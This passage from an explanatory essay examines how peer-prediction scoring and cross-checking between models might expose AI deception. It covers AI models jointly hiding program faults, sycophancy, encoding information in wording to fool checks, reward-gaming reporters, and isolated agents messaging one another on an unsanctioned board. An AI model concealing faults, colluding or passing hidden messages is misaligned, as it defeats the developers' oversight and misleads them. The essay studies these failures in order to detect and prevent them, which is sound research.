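where A_s and A_t are their answers and the expert supplies both probabilities. If the expert gives A_t a probability of 1 in 1,000 on its own and 1 in 200 after reading A_s, then s earns ln 5, or about 1.6. Each participant's final score is its average over all the other participants and all the experts. In effect this is the logarithmic rule of Miller and colleagues with a baseline subtracted.

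To obtain the probabilities, Qiu and colleagues first show the expert three earlier questions with both participants' answers, so it can learn how each tends to respond. They then show it the new question and A_s, and compute the probability it assigns to the exact text of A_t. They repeat this without any of s's answers. Participant s can score well even when the two disagree, because a correct solution to a tricky problem can help the expert predict where a weaker participant will go wrong. A confused solution is much less useful for predicting a correct one.

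### The theorems

The first theorem in the paper assumes that all participants and experts have a common prior about everyone's answers. Under this assumption, honest answers and honest probabilities are an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. An honest participant's expected score equals the mutual information between its answer and the others', a standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Altering an answer can't add information, so it can't raise this score.

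In the program example, an honest model would earn 0.015 on average. If all the models approved everything, they would earn zero, because an expert that knew this would predict their answers perfectly without help. As in the other schemes, though, the models would earn as much as they would by telling the truth if they all used a reversible code that the expert understood.

Models trained on different data won't share a prior exactly. The second theorem therefore lets priors differ, provided that participants and experts draw them from the same population and that neither the priors nor the links between answers vary without limit. With enough participants and experts, honesty is then approximately an equilibrium. The number required of each is

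$$\frac{16(I_0+L_0)}{\epsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{I_0+L_0}{\epsilon}+\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\delta}\right)$$

Here I₀ limits how strongly one answer can affect the probability of another, L₀ limits how far priors can differ, and |𝒜| is the number of possible answers. A participant can gain at most ε by lying, and the guarantee fails with probability at most δ.

If I₀ and L₀ are both 1, ε is 0.1, δ is 0.05 and the question has four possible answers, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts. For free-form answers of up to about 1,000 characters, it requires more than a million of each. Most of the paper's experiments use about four participants and one expert, so the theorem can't explain their good results.

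### How well the scores track quality and honesty

The experiments use 37,079 questions from 85 fields, from mathematics to law, and models with 135 million to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size). The questions have known answers, but Qiu and colleagues use those answers only to check the results.

When a 7-billion-parameter expert scored three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, the larger versions generally received higher scores. Averaged by field, scores and accuracy had a correlation of 0.50. It was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method therefore seems to work best where answers involve a chain of reasoning.

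Qiu and colleagues also compared peer prediction with the usual alternative, in which a model acts as judge and gives each answer a mark from 1 to 10. The table shows how closely each method's scores for individual answers matched their correctness, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

| Size of the expert or judge (parameters) | Correlation with correctness, peer prediction | Correlation with correctness, model as judge |
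|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, so the comparison between the columns matters more than the absolute numbers. Peer prediction did better than judging with the smallest models but worse with the larger ones. A developer with a capable judge it trusts should probably use the judge.

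To test resistance to deception, Qiu and colleagues ran several copies of the same model and told some to give false but convincing answers. They measured how well the scores identified the honest copies. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts and judges had between 135 million and 7 billion. Judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the gap in size grew, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. It also improved with more participants and more experts.

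Their explanation is that a capable expert can work out the answer for itself, so another participant's answer barely changes its forecast. A weak expert depends on the answer it reads, so an honest answer helps it a lot and a deceptive one misleads it badly. That would explain why the scores become less useful as the expert improves, but not why correct answers scored lower than wrong ones when the expert was the 7-billion-parameter model.

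The advantage of a small expert is also uneven. In another test, Qiu and colleagues counted how often the honest copy of a model outscored the deceptive copy on the same question. With a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as the participant, the honest copy scored higher on 77% to 80% of questions with the three smallest experts, 44% with a 3-billion-parameter expert, and 74% with an expert the same size as the participant. Across all the pairings tested, the figure ranged from 44% to 81%.

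A success rate of 70% is enough to identify a model that deceives all the time. If the questions were independent, the honest copy would outscore the deceptive one on most of 25 questions about 98% of the time. That rate is much less useful against a model that answers thousands of questions honestly and lies about one, because the developer has only that one answer to judge by.

### Training with the scores

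Qiu and colleagues also used the scores to repair a model they had deliberately damaged. They made the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 less accurate by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then built 120,000 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer to the same question, and trained the model to prefer the high-scoring one. The answers came from four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive. The only expert was a 135-million-parameter model, about a sixtieth of their size.

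This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on a judge's scores, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. The training result is stronger evidence than the evaluation results, because training gives a model many opportunities to exploit flaws in a scoring rule. However, only one of the four copies was instructed to deceive, so most of the pairs probably contained an honest answer for the model to learn from.

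The method takes more computing time than having a judge model mark the answers. On about 37,000 questions, comparing two 8-billion-parameter participants took 20 to 80 hours on one graphics processor, while having a judge the same size as the expert mark one such model's answers took 10 to 30 hours.

Nearly all the deception in these experiments came from models that were prompted to deceive. The exception is MisleadLM, which other researchers had trained on human feedback and which had learned to mislead people without being told to. Small experts could also pick out its answers, and the results again improved as the expert became smaller. The experiments test whether peer prediction can detect a model that deceives because of its instructions or training while other models answer the same questions independently.

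The number of honest participants also matters. When Qiu and colleagues used four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored higher. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two of the four participants deceived, and results were mixed when three did. The deceivers followed the same kind of prompt but could not coordinate.

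### Games between models

Other experiments have used peer prediction to make models more accurate. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *peer elicitation game*, in which one model generates answers and three others, the discriminators, judge whether each answer is correct. All four models have about 7 billion parameters. The discriminators earn the determinant-based payment described above. After each round, an algorithm shifts each discriminator's judgements towards those that would have earned more, without retraining the model. The generator earns a reward for matching the discriminators' majority verdict.

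Chen and colleagues compared the discriminators' majority answers after the game with answers chosen from the same models by four other methods. One was the *consensus game*, in which a generator and a single discriminator earn rewards for agreeing with each other.

| Test | Best of the four other methods | Peer elicitation game |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 78.0% | 87.0% |
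| MMLU (many subjects) | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA (postgraduate science) | 18.1% | 22.5% |

The gains on the middle two tests are large. On GPQA, the result is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the game doesn't help much when the models have little relevant knowledge to begin with.

On MMLU, the two weaker discriminators improved from 42% and 46% to about 69%, while the strongest improved from 63% to 68%. The discriminators apparently pooled some of their information, because copying can't explain why the strongest improved. Most of the weaker two's improvement might have come from learning to copy the strongest.

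The proof that honesty is each discriminator's best strategy assumes that the questions are alike, that each discriminator treats them all the same way, and that the discriminators' judgements are independent given the truth. Chen and colleagues justify the last assumption by noting that the models run separately, but models that learned the same mistakes from the same data will repeat them even when run separately. The experiment shows that the game can improve accuracy, but it doesn't test whether the game can uncover a lie, because none of the discriminators had a reason to deceive.

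### One model as its own peers

Mytsyk and colleagues come closer to the problem of concealed knowledge. They study *sycophancy*, in which a model drops the answer it would otherwise give because the user seems to believe something else. They ask a 3-billion-parameter model the same true-or-false question 64 times, along with a user's mistaken or correct opinion, and score the responses with a Bayesian Truth Serum as if they came from 64 respondents. Each response contains an answer and a prediction, and its score becomes the reward in training, so no one has to supply the correct answers.

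On a test set of 100 questions, the share of answers that changed when the user expressed an opinion fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy when users expressed opinions rose from 80% to 93%. The method performed about as well as two existing methods that train on correct answers and better than a third, but it required considerably more computing.

All 64 responses come from the same model, so this reward can encourage the model to report what it would have answered without pressure, but it can't correct a mistake the model makes every time. The proof shows that, in a large group, a sycophantic answer earns less on average than an honest one, but not that training will make the model less sycophantic.

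Unanimous answers were a problem here too. If all 64 responses give the same answer and confidently predict it, each scores zero, so the training algorithm has nothing to learn from and the model stays in that state. Mytsyk and colleagues saw this happen in two training runs, one of which omitted the reward for accurate predictions. Inverting every answer would score as well as answering honestly, but a model that starts out mostly honest would have to pass through lower-scoring mixtures of the two to get there.

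Mytsyk and colleagues also tested two versions of Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule designed for small groups. Neither reduced sycophancy, even though honesty is an equilibrium under both. A different rule, which rewards rarer answers more, did. This suggests that the extra reward for an unexpected answer matters more in training than whether honesty is an equilibrium. They call this a conjecture, since they tested only four rules on one set of questions and ran each configuration once.

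### Voting, judging and debate

A majority vote rewards an answer for being common, while the Bayesian Truth Serum rewards it for being more common than expected. If 40% of models reject a program when they had predicted that 25% would, the program passes a majority vote, but the Bayesian Truth Serum gives the higher information score to the models that rejected it. Voting also requires answers that match exactly, so it can't compare two long arguments. With only two models, any disagreement is a tie. Qiu and colleagues found that peer prediction could often distinguish an honest model from a deceptive one even with only two models.

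Voting can work very well where it is possible. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compares a consensus among models from different developers with a single model that checks its own candidate answers. The consensus was more accurate on all seven reasoning tests, for both of the models used to produce candidates. A developer with multiple-choice questions and mostly honest models may therefore need nothing more elaborate than a vote.

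Peer prediction also differs from having models grade one another's work. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), each model ranks a set of anonymous answers that includes its own. A persuasive but false answer could do well in this ranking. Peer prediction instead scores an answer by how much it helps predict what the other models independently wrote, without asking any model to judge another's answer.

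Debate gives up that independence, because models read and criticise one another's arguments before a judge or a vote settles the question. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), which studied groups of models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, found that some models reach confident agreement on false claims by talking to one another. Agreement reached this way is not evidence that the models separately found the same thing. But a debater can point to the faulty line of code, which the developer can then check directly, whereas a low peer-prediction score only indicates that something about an answer is unusual.

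## Shared errors and joint concealment among AI models

The buyer's lottery keeps a low-cost contractor honest because the contractor wants money and expects the other contractor's report to expose a lie. The buyer must also know how closely the two costs are related, and the contractors must not tell matching lies, whether by colluding or without any agreement. A developer that checks AI models against one another needs an equivalent of each condition.

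### Whether the score matters to a model

A model can't refuse to take part or go bankrupt, so two of the contractor scheme's difficulties disappear and the developer can set the stakes as high as it likes. But a score changes a model's behaviour only if the developer trains the model on it, and the evidence that such training works comes mainly from experiments on small models by Qiu and colleagues and by Mytsyk and colleagues. Neither group tested a model that was honest only when it expected to be scored.

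A developer can also score a finished model without training it further. The score then gives the model no reason to be honest, but a model whose answers fit badly with its peers' may be worth examining more closely.

### Whether a model's knowledge tells it what its peers will say

Suppose a program has a serious fault and the developer asks five models whether it is safe to run. Here are four possible situations:

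| Situation | What the models answer | What could change the answers |
|---|---|---|
| One model hides the fault and the others report it | One approves, four reject | Penalising the model that disagrees |
| No model has noticed the fault | All approve | More capable models, or more information |
| All have learned that this kind of code is safe, which is wrong | All approve | A model that learned something different |
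| All know about the fault and have the same reason to hide it | All approve | Removing that reason from at least one model |

Peer scoring works only when most of the models are honest and informed. A model that finds the fault then expects the others to report it, so it would expect to lose points by hiding it. If all the models have a reason to hide the fault, each expects the others to approve the program and would expect to lose points by reporting the fault.

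It takes little concealment by one model to reverse the other's incentive to report problems. In the earlier example of two reviewers, when a model finds a problem, the chance that an honest peer will reject the program is 46%. Under the logarithmic score, the model gains by rejecting the program only if that chance is above about 37%. So if its peer hides more than about a fifth of the problems it finds, the model scores higher by hiding its own.

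If several developers train their models on ratings from users who like approval, each model can learn to give it without any agreement among the models.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose the program is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and each model gives the right verdict 80% of the time. One approval makes the program four times as likely to be sound as faulty. If the models' errors are independent, five approvals raise the odds to 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. If the models always make the same mistakes, five approvals provide no more evidence than one, and the chance of a fault is still 20%.

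A small amount of sharing does most of the damage. Suppose one program in ten uses a library that models tend to misunderstand. On these programs all the models give the same verdict, which is right 80% of the time, and on the rest their errors are independent. These are the odds that a program is sound if every model approves it:

| Number of models | All errors independent | Same verdict on one program in ten | Same verdict on every program |
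|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 11.7 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 5 | 1,024 to 1 | 18.5 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 20 | about a trillion to 1 | 4.5 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

In the middle column, twenty approvals are weaker evidence than five. Twenty independent models would all approve a sound program only about 1% of the time, so when all twenty approve, the program probably uses the confusing library. If every model hides every fault it finds, unanimous approval leaves the odds unchanged at 1 to 1.

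*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) derives a similar result for models that judge answers by giving them numerical marks. Suppose each of J judges makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. If disagreement is the average squared distance between the judges' marks and their mean, its expected value is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

With five judges and σ² equal to 1, raising ρ from 0 to 0.9 reduces disagreement from 0.8 to 0.08 but increases the variance of the error in the average mark from 0.2 to 0.92. The judges therefore look most reliable when their average is least reliable. The paper concludes that no analysis of the marks alone can identify an error that all the judges share. Identifying one requires outside information or further assumptions.

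### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It uses models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
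| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Random choice is a weak baseline for judging shared errors, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and even unrelated models would often choose the same one. But shared errors are a problem for a developer that relies on agreement between models, whatever their cause.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and compared the models' ratings with their own. For two models from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates how alike the models are, because any mistake in a human rating affects both models' differences from it.

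Models from the same company shared more errors, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Kim and colleagues also estimate that two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer more often, by 13.5 points on Helm and 5 on Hugging Face, after allowing for whether they came from the same company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that corrects for accuracy, because two good models will often agree simply by being right:

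$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c_obs is how often the two models would agree if each drew its answers at random from the probabilities it assigns to the options, and c_exp is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would. Two models that are right 80% of the time on questions with four options would agree on 65% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, κ is 0.28.

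Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, and also within individual subjects. Harder questions explained little of the trend. Since the comparisons were only across developers, the trend can't come from errors shared by one company's models through common descent, but it could still come from different companies training on much the same text.

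Both studies found that similarity grows with ability among models available by early 2025. Today's models are far stronger, and the trend may not have continued. Even if it has, better models make fewer mistakes to share. Two independent models with 60% accuracy are both wrong on 16% of questions, while two models with 95% accuracy can't both be wrong on more than 5%, however alike they are. The developer faces fewer shared errors, but comparing models is less likely to reveal those that remain.

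These figures describe mistakes on exam questions, where the models had no obvious reason to conceal anything. They are direct evidence of shared ignorance and error, but only indirect evidence of joint concealment.

### Whether the developer can estimate the relation

A developer has far more data than most regulators. Ofwat compares 16 companies, while a developer can put thousands of questions to every model at little cost. If the developer knows the answers, it can measure how often the models are right or wrong together.

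On questions whose answers the developer doesn't know, it can measure only how the models' *reports* are related, and those reports already reflect any concealment. Models that hid nearly every fault would produce the same data as honest models that rarely noticed one. The developer could assume that the relation it measured on questions with known answers also holds on the others, but a model has more opportunity to hide things where nobody can check.

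A model's origins don't reliably predict how it will behave. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Using another model as a judge doesn't solve the problem. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. Every judge favoured models that resembled it, even after allowing for accuracy. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 marked 71% of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's answers as correct and 67% of those from a 70-billion-parameter Llama, although the smaller Qwen had scored 41% and Llama 51% on a multiple-choice version of the same test. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts any mistake it would also make. They recommend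 calibrating each pair of model and judge against known answers.

### Whether the models coordinate

Two copies of a model that receive the same question perform the same calculation, apart from the randomness in choosing each word. If that calculation leads one copy to hide a fault, it will probably lead the other to hide it too, with no need for messages, trust or payment between them. In Laffont and Martimort's model, collusion can fail because the contractors don't know each other's costs. Copies with the same input have no such private information, so they are more like two firms with the same owner.

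Different models can coordinate by choosing the most obvious answer. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, study the common practice of giving two people the same task and scoring them by how closely their answers match. They show that this elicits common knowledge, meaning what both people know, know that the other knows, and so on, rather than the truth. Suppose two models have each found an obscure fault in a widely used program, but neither is sure that the other has. Each knows that the program has a good reputation and can count on the other to know this, so approving the program is the safer way to match.

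Models can also communicate despite attempts to keep them apart. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board.

### Whether training leads to honesty

Even if the scoring rule is right and the models don't coordinate, training might produce a model that earns a high score without being honest. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is always correct.

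In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather using reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers can check its answers about these, but they have no record of sunshine. One possible AI reports its own best estimate. Another gives the answer it expects the developers to mark as correct. The two behave identically on every question the developers can check, so the feedback can't favour either. But they may give different answers about sunshine.

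A peer score is also feedback on behaviour, so it seems to have the same limitation. A model that reports what it believes can earn the same score as one that works out which report will score best, as long as their peers are honest. The difference appears only when the peers start hiding something.

The theorem rules out certainty that training will work, which is a demanding standard, but it doesn't establish how often training fails in practice. It applies to strategies that have no preference between equally capable agents, so a method that examined models' internal workings and favoured honest models could fall outside it. In experiments so far, some of the peer-scoring methods in the previous section made models more accurate, but two training runs ended with a model that gave the same answer every time.

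### Several reporters for one model

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, considered cross-checking in a slightly different setting. An AI guarding a diamond in a vault predicts what the vault's camera will show, then chooses its actions. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond while the camera still showed it in place. The AI's predictions depend on this information, but a person watching the predicted video would see nothing wrong. The developer therefore adds a *reporter*, a component that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

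The developer can train the reporter only on cases that people understand. The reporter might learn to translate the AI's information or to simulate what a person watching the video would say. Both do equally well in training, but only the translator reveals a theft that the camera misses.

As a practical precaution, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters using different methods, data and human labellers, and treat an action as dangerous if *any* of them reported tampering. A majority vote would be a mistake, because if most reporters simulate a person, they will all report that the diamond is safe and outvote a single translator. A reporter that describes a theft no person could have seen probably got the information from the AI's internal state.

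The rule needs only one good reporter, but it is sensitive to false alarms. If 20 reporters each raise a false alarm 1% of the time, independently, the developer will get at least one false alarm on 18% of harmless actions. Christiano and colleagues also warn that the argument fails as soon as training rewards reporters for saying alarming things or for being different from one another. An unusual answer could then result from the reward.

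Christiano and colleagues draw a parallel with a result in computer science about *provers*, which try to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true. A verifier that can question two provers separately can check far more claims than it could with one, because neither prover knows what the other has been asked. This works even if the provers agree on a strategy beforehand, so two copies thinking alike doesn't by itself make the checks fail. The verifier needs a set of questions that no false story can answer consistently. Christiano and colleagues suspect that no such set exists for their reporters, and that a dishonest reporter could learn to look consistent under any checks that people can apply. They call this argument far from watertight.

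In 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes one idea for making a group of reporters more varied by showing each a random part of the AI's internal state. Some reporters might then see enough to translate but too little to simulate a person. The Center objected that simulating a person might require less of the internal state than translating does. If so, any part large enough for an honest reporter would also be large enough for a dishonest one.

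A more popular proposal resembles peer prediction. It rewards a reporter if its answers help a second AI with some task, such as predicting the first AI's internal state. The Alignment Research Center replied that the reporter could pass information in code by varying its phrasing without changing its meaning. Allowing only a few possible answers would prevent this, but the reporter could still encode information in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The same objection applies to peer scores for long answers, since one answer could help predict another through its wording instead of its content.

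These objections come from a worst-case method. The Center rejects a proposal if it can describe one plausible world in which the proposal fails, so its objections don't show that using several reporters would usually fail. Christiano and colleagues put using several reporters first among the things they would do if they had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice.

### Different models, separate answers and known questions

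Choosing models from different developers may do little to reduce shared errors. Kim and colleagues' estimates for the Hugging Face leaderboard imply that two otherwise average models with the same company and architecture would choose the same wrong answer about 54% of the time. The figure is about 40% for two models that differ in both respects, and 13% for random choice. Using models that differ in both respects therefore removes only about a third of the excess over random choice. Goel and colleagues likewise suggest that a different architecture may not be enough to make models err differently.

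Nor does the pair that disagrees most always reveal the most. *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* gives a contrived but clear example, in which a summarising model has to answer a yes-or-no question. The right answer is the summariser's own first guess if models 1 and 2 agree, and the opposite if they don't. These two models agree 90% of the time, but hearing from both lets the summariser answer correctly every time. Models 3 and 4 are each right 80% of the time and disagree more often, yet with their help the summariser is right only about 93% of the time. (*Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) puts this at 80%, but that overlooks how often the first guess is already right.)

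To detect concealment, a developer needs models that have the same knowledge but different incentives to disclose it. For example, the developer could pair a model trained on user ratings with one trained without them. Training the models on different data helps less and can make detection harder, because a model that never learned about a fault can't expose another model that hides it.

Questioning the models separately takes little effort and is worth doing. The developer can deny them shared memory and files, and can ask each a different question about the same program, which makes a false story harder to keep consistent. These steps prevent models from copying one another's answers and from agreeing on a story after they have seen the questions. They do not affect mistakes or motives that the models acquired in training.

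Questions with known answers provide outside information that the models' own answers can't. If a group of models jointly hides a fault in one program out of every hundred, 300 thorough checks of randomly chosen programs have a 95% chance of catching at least one case. If the group hides a fault in only one program out of ten thousand, the developer needs about 30,000 checks for the same chance. Checks can also deter models from hiding faults. When a model gains 1 point by hiding a fault and the developer checks one program in a hundred, a penalty of more than 100 points outweighs the gain on average, provided the model can't tell which programs the developer will check.

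That proviso is hard to satisfy, because the developer can check only what it understands, and a capable model may learn the limits of that understanding. Christiano and colleagues suggest training some reporters on data that the AI has never seen, so that the AI can't be sure what its evaluators can detect. A developer could also plant faults in long programs, so that it knows the right answer without having to find the fault. But this tests the model only on faults that someone has thought of. As the weather example of Friedl and colleagues shows, a model can pass every such test and still answer differently about something that no one knows how to check.
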